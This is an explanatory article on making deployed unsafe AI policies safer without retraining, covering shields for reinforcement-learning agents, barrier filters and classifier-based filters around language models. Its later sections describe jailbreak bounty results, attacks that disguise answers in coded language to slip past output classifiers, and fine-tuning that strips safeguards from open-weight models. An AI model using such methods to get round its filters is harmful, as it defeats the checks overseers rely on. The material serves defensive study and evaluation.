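# Making a deployed unsafe AI policy safer without retraining it from scratch

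## What is an unsafe deployed policy, and where can it be patched?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how systems learn to act, a policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. A warehouse robot's policy turns camera images into wheel speeds, and a chatbot's policy turns a conversation into the next words of a reply. In modern systems, the rule is usually a neural network. Sometimes an owner learns only after deployment that a system behaves dangerously. For example, a car may cut corners in the rain, or a chatbot may explain how to make a poison when a user frames the question as fiction. The owner can then train a new network from scratch or patch the old one. A patch is any change to a deployed policy, or to the software around it, that stops short of full retraining. It can make dangerous behaviour rarer without removing the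 underlying ability.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number that scores the immediate result) and arrives in a new state. A policy may always choose the same action in a given state, or it may choose at random, taking action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Bista's example is a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd earns a lot of reward now, but if the battery is low, it is better to leave and recharge.

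Cost is a second signal, which counts what the system should avoid, such as collisions. Engineers often track it separately and set a budget for it, because a penalty folded into the reward can fail. Bista points out that if a collision subtracts 100 points from the reward, an agent may still collide when it expects to gain more elsewhere. So a policy can be unsafe even though its training worked as designed. It can also be unsafe because it has met a state that never came up in training. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) try to fix this weakness of learned controllers in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*. Their typical safety requirement is that a system starting in a safe state does not reach an unsafe one within a fixed number of steps. A deployed policy is unsafe when, in the conditions it meets, it breaks such a requirement more often than its owner can accept.

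A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers it uses to compute its output. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of setting these weights. In this stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage that adjusts the existing weights using far less data.

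A language model is a policy because it generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus every token so far, the action as the choice of the next token from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, and the new state as the old text with that token added. In training, the reward is a score for the response.

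*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a robot's wheels may slip, whereas a token chosen by a language model is always added to the text. All the randomness therefore comes from the model's own choices. This means a chatbot's safeguards don't have to predict physics, though judging what a text means is hardly easier. Once a developer connects the model to a web browser or an email account, its text triggers real events, and the results become unpredictable again.

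### Why owners patch

The obvious reason not to retrain a model from scratch is expense. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, using 246 million hours of computing on H100 chips. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, so the true figure could be quite different. Developing a model also costs more than its final training run. At the three companies Epoch AI compared, including MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for only a minority of spending on computing for research and development. A robot controller costs far less to train, so the other reasons matter more there.

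Delay is one obstacle to retraining. Vendors of language models typically release major versions once or twice a year, according to *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), and in the meantime customers keep running a model with known flaws. Another obstacle is missing data. Zhou and colleagues assume that the person repairing a controller has its weights but not its training data. Most companies that build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are in the same position. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that these releases usually leave out the datasets and the training pipeline.

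Finally, the old policy is mostly good, and a network trained from scratch would have new faults that someone would have to find. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a repaired policy that departs as little as possible from the original, and they formulate this as an optimisation problem.

Patching starts with a network already trained on dangerous material, whereas a developer who retrains can leave that material out entirely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's pretraining data. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities through fine-tuning than models that relied on safeguards added after pretraining.

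### Tendency and competence

A policy's tendency to act unsafely and its ability to do so are different properties, and a patch may change one without changing the other. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as something it tends to do. For example, a model may know how to instruct someone in making a biological weapon but refrain from doing so. Unsafe competence is the capability to carry out the unsafe behaviour, whether or not the policy ever does.

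*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having a capability (competence) from successfully displaying it (performance). Ordinary observation shows only performance, and when a model refuses a request, its performance is very weak evidence of its competence. For example, a model that declines to explain nerve agents may know nothing about them or a great deal.

General ability barely predicts tendency either. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general language ability with how safely they behaved in its tests and found a correlation of only about 0.10. Developers therefore need to test the two separately. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does this. It gives the model's score on a virology test (23.8%, against 22.0% for human experts) and separately assesses the model's tendency to state things that contradict its own knowledge.

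In 2025, several developers could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They were relying on the safeguards to limit the models' tendency to give such help, even if the models were competent to give it.

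To measure a competence that a model never shows, evaluators can vary the inputs or train the network a little further, and see how soon the behaviour returns. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend judging the danger by what a well-resourced team could extract through fine-tuning, rather than by how the model behaves on release. The weakness of this test is that fine-tuning may teach a skill instead of revealing one. If the behaviour returns after a handful of training steps, the model probably had the skill all along, but if it takes weeks of training on detailed instructions, the trainers may have taught it from scratch. Evidence between these extremes is open to argument.

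### Four places to intervene

A patch can act on the inputs to a policy, on its proposed outputs, on its internal states or on its weights.

Arif and colleagues built an example of the first kind. They put 50 artificial tokens (strings of numbers, not readable words) in front of every prompt and tuned them until the model's answers resembled those of a safer model. They left the model's weights unchanged. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the added tokens came to 0.003% of the model's parameters, small enough to send to customers like a software update. The tokens cut toxic output substantially, while the instruction "Generate safe responses" had helped only marginally.

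Engineers can patch a policy at its output by adding a component that checks what it produces. For an agent, this component is a shield, which checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. For a language model, it is usually a safety classifier, a separate model that blocks text it classifies as harmful. Many systems also run a classifier on the inputs. Bista warns that if engineers add such a filter only at runtime, "the policy may never internalize safety".

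Internal states lie between the two ends. Each layer of a network passes a long list of numbers to the next, and a patch can alter those numbers without changing the stored weights. Arif and colleagues concede that methods that reach inside the layers can bring larger improvements than their own prefix. However, such a patch has to fit one particular network design.

The remaining option is to change the weights through fine-tuning on safe examples, targeted repair, or unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge. Every copy of the modified model includes the change, while patches at the other three places work only when they are running.

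### A small example

A hypothetical warehouse robot at a junction can take an unsafe shortcut through a forklift lane, take a longer safe route, or wait. Its owner considers two patches.

| | Unsafe shortcut | Safe route | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Shortcut blocked, the rest rescaled | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Blocking removes the shortcut and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so that they add up to 1. A visitor to the warehouse would see almost no difference between the two patched robots. If anything, the blocked robot is safer, because the fine-tuned robot still has a 1% chance of taking the shortcut at each visit to the junction, which gives it about a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 100 visits.

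The block does not change the network, which still gives the shortcut a probability of 0.6. If the block fails, or an engineer switches it off to speed up deliveries, the robot immediately goes back to taking the shortcut on six visits out of ten. It also does so wherever the block does not recognise the lane, for example after somebody has moved the shelves.

Fine-tuning leaves no separate part to switch off. The owner could fully restore the old behaviour by reloading the old weights. Otherwise, bringing it back takes more training, and how much depends on what the fine-tuning did. Networks of this kind typically compute a score for each action, then turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Lowering the shortcut's score by 5 and changing nothing else gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.74 and 0.25, which match the bottom row of the table. So the fine-tuning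 may have only lowered that score and left the skill of steering between forklifts intact. In that case, a little training for some other purpose, such as faster delivery, might raise the score again. Or the fine-tuning may have destroyed the steering skill. The table would look the same either way, so researchers examine the network's internals or try to reverse the patch to tell which happened.

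### Measures

For agents, the basic measure is the violation rate, the share of runs (or of single steps) in which the system breaks its safety requirement. The rate depends on the unit counted. The robot at the junction breaks its requirement in 1% of single visits, but at least once in 63% of runs of a hundred visits.

For language models the usual counterpart is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. This rate counts a vague, useless answer the same as a working recipe. The StrongREJECT score instead grades each response from 0 to 1 on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive changes to a model, uses StrongREJECT as its main measure of harm. Across the altered models in its experiments, rises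 in StrongREJECT correlated only moderately, at between 0.54 and 0.71, with rises on three other safety tests. Small differences between two patches on any single score therefore deserve some suspicion.

A robot that never moves would score well on safety, so two other measures are needed. False positives are harmless actions or requests that a safeguard blocks, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Retained performance is how well the patched policy still does its ordinary work, measured by deliveries per hour for the robot or by scores on a general exam such as MMLU-Pro for a language model. Hossain and colleagues also apply this check to attacks. In their main comparison, they count an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score, because a model that no longer refuses but can't reason is of little use to a criminal.

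All of these numbers depend on the test setting. A low attack success rate in a chat window doesn't show that the same model will resist attacks when it acts as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a language model's answers about hypothetical situations are a poor guide to what it does as an agent with tools and a stream of messy information, though they call their case preliminary and the matter an open empirical question.

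### Who can undo a patch

What a patch has to withstand depends on who has access to the system, and to how much of it.

An ordinary user can only send inputs, so they cannot switch off a filter on the company's servers. They can still look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

Customers can do more when a company lets them fine-tune a hosted model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. Tse and colleagues note that this can still override safeguards. The company can screen the training data and keep its filters running, but Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that use data designed to pass the screening. Customers can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally by fine-tuning on harmless data.

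Anyone who holds a model's weights can change the model however they like. Input and output filters work only if the holder chooses to run them, so the only remaining protection is changes made inside the weights, and the holder can train against those too. Later fixes are also harder to deliver, because a company that hosts its model can update it for every user at once, while a fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it. Skill and money still limit what a holder can do, since the largest models take substantial computing power to run and retrain. But Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download.

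## How does a shield stop an agent from carrying out unsafe actions?

The block on the warehouse robot's shortcut is a very small shield, with which an engineer forbade one action at one junction. Nobody could list the forbidden actions by hand for every situation a robot might meet, and a handwritten list would also miss actions that look harmless but lead to a place where a crash is unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing the list instead. An engineer supplies a safety rule and a model of the environment, and an algorithm works out which actions are safe in each state.

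### From a rule to a list of safe actions

The rule a shield enforces is called a safety specification. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, such as "the robot never occupies the same floor cell as a forklift". Some rules depend on the past. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested a rule in the Atari game Seaquest that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A screenshot of the game doesn't show whether the submarine is breaking this rule, so the shield must also count steps.

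The model lists the states that can follow each action in each state. It is usually a Markov decision process, which also gives the probability of each next state. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. A model for the warehouse needs the positions of the robot and the forklifts, but not the contents of the boxes.

The algorithm then works backwards from the accidents. Suppose the forklift lane is too narrow for the robot to turn round. A robot that has just entered the lane hasn't hit anything yet, but if every action it can take might end in a collision, the algorithm marks that state as unsafe too. It then looks for states in which every action might lead to a marked state, marks those, and repeats until it finds no more. The remaining states are safe, and an action is allowed in a safe state if it cannot lead to a marked one. Every safe state has at least one allowed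 action, or the algorithm would have marked it. A robot that starts in a safe state and takes only allowed actions therefore never crashes, provided the model is right.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or it can check the agent's choice afterwards and replace any action that would break the rule. The second option suits a deployed policy because the policy doesn't have to be able to use a list. The engineer chooses the replacement. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the policy itself rates highest. If the policy assigns a probability to each action, the shield can also remove the unsafe actions and rescale the remaining probabilities, as in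 the junction example.

A shield of this kind never interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule. It also works with any policy, however badly trained, because the list of safe actions depends only on the rule and the model.

### Allowing a little risk

The original, classical kind of shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to an accident. If an agent's wheels can slip, that can rule out almost every action. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) simulated a short corridor with a slippery floor and a pit. Without a shield, an agent that maximized only reward fell into the pit on 12.5% of runs. A classical shield reduced that to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's actions.

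Probabilistic shields accept a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest chance of an accident that any policy could achieve from there. If s′ is an accident, V(s′) is 1. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the shield allows the action if the total is no higher than a chosen threshold.

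With a threshold of 0.01, the shield blocks the shortcut through the forklift lane because it has a 0.02 chance of an immediate collision, which careful driving afterwards can't reduce. Another route has a 0.001 chance of an immediate collision and a 0.3 chance of putting the robot on a wet patch, where even the best driving has a 0.01 chance of a collision. Otherwise the robot reaches dry floor and can avoid any further risk. The total risk is 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.004, so the shield allows this route.

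Sometimes every available action exceeds the risk threshold, for instance because the robot has already slid towards a forklift. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the least risky actions.

Researchers tested shields in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds they built by adding hazards to a popular research library. In one world, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. They trained agents without a shield and with shields set to thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, averaging five runs of each. The shielded agents fell into the lava only a few times and soon earned high rewards. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training. In another world, a patrolling opponent hunts the agent. The shield there allowed no risk, even if the opponent made the worst possible moves. The shielded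 agent learned to reach the goal while avoiding capture, but the unshielded one never learned to escape reliably.

These agents learned with the shield in place, so they could adapt to it. An owner who adds a shield to a finished policy doesn't get this benefit. The method also needs a list of every state, which limits it to small environments for now.

### Risk over a whole run

The 0.004 risk in the example applies only if the robot drives as safely as possible after taking the route, and nothing makes it do so. At the next step the policy may propose another action with a risk of 0.004, and the shield will allow that too, because it checks each step without counting the risks already taken. If the robot takes an independent 0.4% risk at each of 100 steps, its chance of an accident is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%, even though each action is below the 1% threshold.

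An owner usually cares about the risk over a whole run, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always limit that total risk and otherwise leave the policy alone. For example, suppose a fair coin sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a button that causes an accident and a door that doesn't, and the owner accepts an accident in up to half of all runs. A policy that presses the button in only one of the rooms is acceptable, whichever room it is, but a policy that presses it in both always has an accident.

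Suppose the agent is in the left room and reaches for the button. The shield's correct response depends on what the policy would have done in the right room, which this run doesn't show. If the shield blocks the button, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it allows the button in both rooms, it lets through a policy that always has an accident. The proof covers every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0 the conflict disappears, which is why classical shields can be both safe and unobtrusive.

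Heck and colleagues chose to guarantee that the agent stays within the limit, and they accept that the shield will block some actions unnecessarily. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of what the agent tried to do. It adds each logged action to the allowed list if even the most dangerous policy that the enlarged list permits would stay within the limit. Whether it allows an action can depend on what the agent did earlier in the run.

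They compared this design with a classical shield and with a per-step shield, which blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest option. The table shows results for agents trained only for reward. Each cell gives the chance of reaching a bad state during a run, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed.

| Task and limit per run | No shield | Classical | Per-step | Built from logs |
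|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% allowed | 24.0%, all allowed | 20.0%, 65.6% allowed |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% allowed | 13.9%, 91.5% allowed | 20.0%, 74.3% allowed |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% allowed | 47.9%, all allowed | 5.0%, 84.8% allowed |

In two of these three cases, the per-step shield blocked nothing. In the larger drone task, it outperformed the new shield on both measures, but its designers could not have promised that in advance. The log-based shield met the limit every time, as the proof guarantees when the model is exact.

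Goodall and Belardinelli take the simpler approach of dividing the risk allowed for the whole run into allowances for each step. Their system has a task policy, which pursues reward, and a backup policy, which only tries to stay safe. The system allows an action from the task policy if the risk of taking it and then handing control to the backup policy is below that step's allowance. Otherwise the backup policy acts. They prove that the whole run stays within the risk limit if the allowances add up to no more than that limit and the backup policy meets it from every starting state. In the simplest case, the backup policy carries no risk of its own. Any accident must then come from one of the allowed actions, and the chance that at least one of them goes wrong can't exceed the sum of their risks.

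Dividing a 1% limit equally over 100 steps allows each step a 0.01% risk. The route with a 0.4% risk easily passed the earlier test, but its risk is 40 times this allowance. Goodall and Belardinelli concede that equal division is usually too cautious. They also describe a running balance that subtracts only the immediate risk of each step, so an agent that has been careful can take a riskier step later.

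They compared the method with ProbShield, an earlier shield with a whole-run guarantee, and gave both methods an exact model. In a grid world with a required safety rate of 99%, their agent was safe in 99.7% of runs and scored 26.3, while ProbShield was safe in 98.5% and scored 19.0. In a media-streaming task with a required rate of 96%, their agent's safety rate was 95.1%, give or take 0.9 points, so the shortfall was no larger than the margin of error.

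### Continuous actions

A list of allowed actions works for a robot that can go left, go right or wait. A motor accepts any speed in a range, so engineers usually write the limit as an inequality. They choose a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of danger. A common condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining safety margin. If a proposed action breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies it.

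Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a wall, h is its distance from the wall, and γ is 0.2. In each step, the robot may cover at most 20% of the remaining distance, which is 0.4 metres for the first step. If the policy proposes moving 1 metre towards the wall, the filter shortens the move to 0.4 metres. It would leave a 0.3-metre move unchanged. After the shortened move, the robot is 1.6 metres from the wall and may advance at most 0.32 metres in the next step. If the policy keeps proposing 1-metre moves, the robot will be about 21 centimetres from the wall after ten steps and will never touch it. If the proposed move is diagonal, the filter shortens only the part directed at the wall, so the robot slides along the wall instead of stopping.

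Choosing h is the hard part. Distance works in this example because the robot moves exactly as far as the filter tells it to. A heavier robot travelling at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs 2 metres to stop, so it has no margin left when it is 2 metres from the wall. For that robot, h should be its distance from the wall minus its braking distance.

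### When nobody knows the exact model

So far we have assumed that the shield has the correct probabilities, but in practice engineers have to estimate them from data, and a small sample can make a dangerous action look safe. If a robot has crossed a wet patch ten times without crashing, dividing crashes by crossings gives an estimated risk of zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 31%. The robot would need roughly 370 crossings without a crash to bring the top of that interval below 1%.

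Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from intervals like this one. They estimate a range for each transition probability, then compute the shield as if an opponent picked the worst values in every range. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit. They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, using an overall confidence level of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action.

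The robust shields met the required safety level in all of them. Shields built from plain estimates often missed it with small or moderate numbers of samples, though their agents tended to earn good rewards. The robust shields were overcautious with little data, and in one Pacman version the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build a shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, with three random seeds. That is enough to show that the plain estimates failed but not to confirm a low accident rate, so the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof.

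The robust method needs a simulator in which engineers can try every action safely. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no simulator. It assumes only that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. The agent learns their probabilities as it goes, and by default the system recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. But a cautious shield blocks actions it has little data on, so the agent never collects the data that would show them to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of training steps when it explores at random. This helped in two of the five environments, but it leaves the agent unprotected on those steps.

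Across 100 repetitions of each experiment, the results depended heavily on how far ahead the shield looked. In an environment called crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a look-ahead of up to 75 steps, the shield allowed the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in an unsafe state. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, 0.0% did, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In a simulated aircraft task, the shield's risk threshold was 5%, but the final policies were still unsafe in about 8% of episodes. The shield rarely found an action that met the threshold, so it mostly used its fallback rule.

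Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, extend learned shields to continuous states such as position and speed. Their algorithm uses data to estimate a region in which an agent can remain with high probability, and it allows only actions that keep the agent there. Someone must first supply a small safe region. The algorithm then uses one dataset to propose a larger region and a fresh dataset to certify it, because a region chosen to fit some data will naturally look safe on that same data. They tested the method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The unshielded cars left the permitted range of positions and speeds, while the shielded ones stayed within the estimated region. Hashimoto and colleagues present the cars' paths as illustrations, not statistical evidence.

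### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's proof applies only to its model, so it doesn't cover hazards that the model leaves out. If the warehouse model has no pedestrians, the shield will allow the robot to drive into one. Collecting more data may not help. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that no number of samples can rule out an event that hasn't happened yet, unless the engineer assumes that every possible event has at least some minimum probability, which is a strong assumption for rare accidents. Because shields depend on a model, they are more common for robots than for chatbots, where engineers rely on classifiers that evaluate text directly.

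The specification can fail even when the model is perfect. A rule against touching forklifts allows a robot to park in front of a fire exit. Listing everything a warehouse robot must not do is much harder than stating a rule about lava in a grid world.

The shield must also identify the current state correctly. Pranger and Könighofer's software uses a function, usually written by the engineer, to convert the agent's observations into a state of the model. If a camera mistakes the forklift lane for an ordinary aisle, the shield looks up the wrong list and allows the shortcut. The barrier filter has the same weakness. If the sensor reads 2 metres when the wall is 0.3 metres away, the filter allows a move of 0.4 metres and the robot hits the wall. MiniGridSafe avoids this problem because its software generates the model from the environment. None of the experiments described here involved a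 physical robot, so they provide little evidence of how often such errors would occur in a real warehouse.

Even a perfect shield doesn't remove the robot's preference for the shortcut, and further training under the shield may not either. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that a learning agent can get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high rewards unless the training method explicitly corrects for the shield's interventions. Each intervention may also reduce performance, and these losses add up if the policy keeps proposing the same action. Owners can track the problem by logging every action the shield replaces.

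## How do filters around a language model block harmful answers?

Developers of language models train a safety classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text so that it learns to tell them apart. Nobody can compute a list of forbidden texts as an algorithm computes a shield's forbidden actions, because the same paragraph about a toxin might help a nurse or a poisoner, and there are endless ways to word it. Unlike a shield, the classifier comes with no proof, only error rates measured on a particular set of texts.

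An attacker usually has to get past an input classifier that scores the request, any refusal training the language model has had, and an output classifier that scores the answer.

### Training on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trains its classifiers. Anthropic starts with a constitution, a plain-English list of what is allowed and what isn't. For example, the rules on chemical weapons forbid purifying restricted chemicals but permit explaining high-school chemistry.

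A language model without refusal training then writes requests under each heading, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a subject in unfamiliar wording. The researchers also add a large amount of ordinary harmless text. When a new danger comes up, they can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

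The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, because chatbots display text while they are still generating it. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that estimate passes a threshold. The user can still see whatever appeared before the cutoff. In one of Anthropic's tests, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while this looked like a successful jailbreak.

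### The threshold and the base rate

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The second effect is easy to underestimate, because almost all requests are harmless.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which one in a thousand is harmful, and its classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It blocks 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests, missing 10, but it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in eleven is harmful. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, which may be closer to the real rate for requests about weapons, the same classifier blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one it blocks.

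Developers therefore often set the threshold by first deciding how many harmless requests they are willing to block. In several tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that rate, the classifier in the example would block about 1,000 harmless requests instead of 9,990. The number of harmful requests it would still catch depends on how well it distinguishes them from harmless ones.

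### What the user gets instead

The simplest response to a flagged request is to refuse it, but another model can also answer in its place. Anthropic set up this kind of fallback when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user gets a notice. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they turn the fallback on. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, which tests economically useful work.

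Falling back to a weaker model makes false positives less harmful, because a student with an innocent biology question still gets a decent answer. The developer can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging requests. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This setup is only as safe as the weaker model, so the developer must be willing to let people use that model for the flagged requests.

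### How often attackers get through

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by an early version of its classifiers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent over 3,000 hours on it. None of them got the model to answer all ten test questions about weapons with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

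The first version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a lighter one, which refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. These figures come from automated tests of the second version. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the first version, so no single system in the paper achieved both results.

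Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later found a weakness in the design. The output classifier scored an answer without the question, so an answer in coded language could look harmless. Disguises like these also make the model less accurate. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

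To fix this, the researchers used an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. Since it took 50% more compute to run, they put a smaller classifier in front of it to check every exchange and pass on only the suspicious tenth. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag only triggers a second check. However, the second classifier can't catch what the first one misses, because it only checks flagged exchanges.

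In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model has already computed inside its own layers:

harm score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of internal numbers at the current token, w holds a learned weight for each, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For one mid-sized open model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

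The probe is hard to train because two conversations can begin with the same harmless words even if only one later turns harmful. If every token carries the label of its whole conversation, the probe learns to score the shared opening at about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and, during training, giving the most weight to the places where the score is highest. The score can then stay low until something harmful appears. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system blocks the exchange if a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores is too high.

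The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
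| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The filters' compute use clearly fell. The improvement in safety is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final design were as weak as the first, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools.

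Anthropic's researchers designed these systems and also ran the tests. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), who had no commercial stake in the results, ran separate tests in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They tried ten published attacks on seven language models, using six filters from various developers to check the inputs and, where the filter supported it, the outputs. Earlier studies had mostly attacked the language model alone, which overstates how easily attacks succeed against a system that also has filters.

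One attack, which disguises requests by rewriting them, got harmful answers from the unfiltered GPT-4o 76% of the time. When Meta's filter LlamaGuard checked both requests and answers, only 3% of the attempts got past it. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past the filter and also produces a harmful answer, so the attack's success rate against GPT-4o with LlamaGuard was at most 3%. The choice of filter matters a great deal, since OpenAI's moderation filter missed 39% of the same attempts.

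Xin and colleagues also measured false positives, using 417 plainly worded harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics. LlamaGuard flagged 96% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, flagged 99% of the harmful requests and 14% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard, another filter from Meta, flagged every request, harmful or harmless, so its near-perfect record against jailbreaks is meaningless. The harmless requests were deliberately difficult (one asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved), so these filters would block a much smaller share of ordinary traffic.

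The attacks mostly date from 2023 and 2024, and their inventors generally designed them to get past a language model's refusals, not a filter. The results show that a good filter stops attackers who haven't prepared for it. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program knew about the classifiers and could adapt to them, so those tests are better evidence of how well filters stop determined attackers.

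### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept redirecting such tasks to that model. Fable 5's weights still contain the full unsafe competence, but users can't reach it as long as the filters work.

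Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the filters, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

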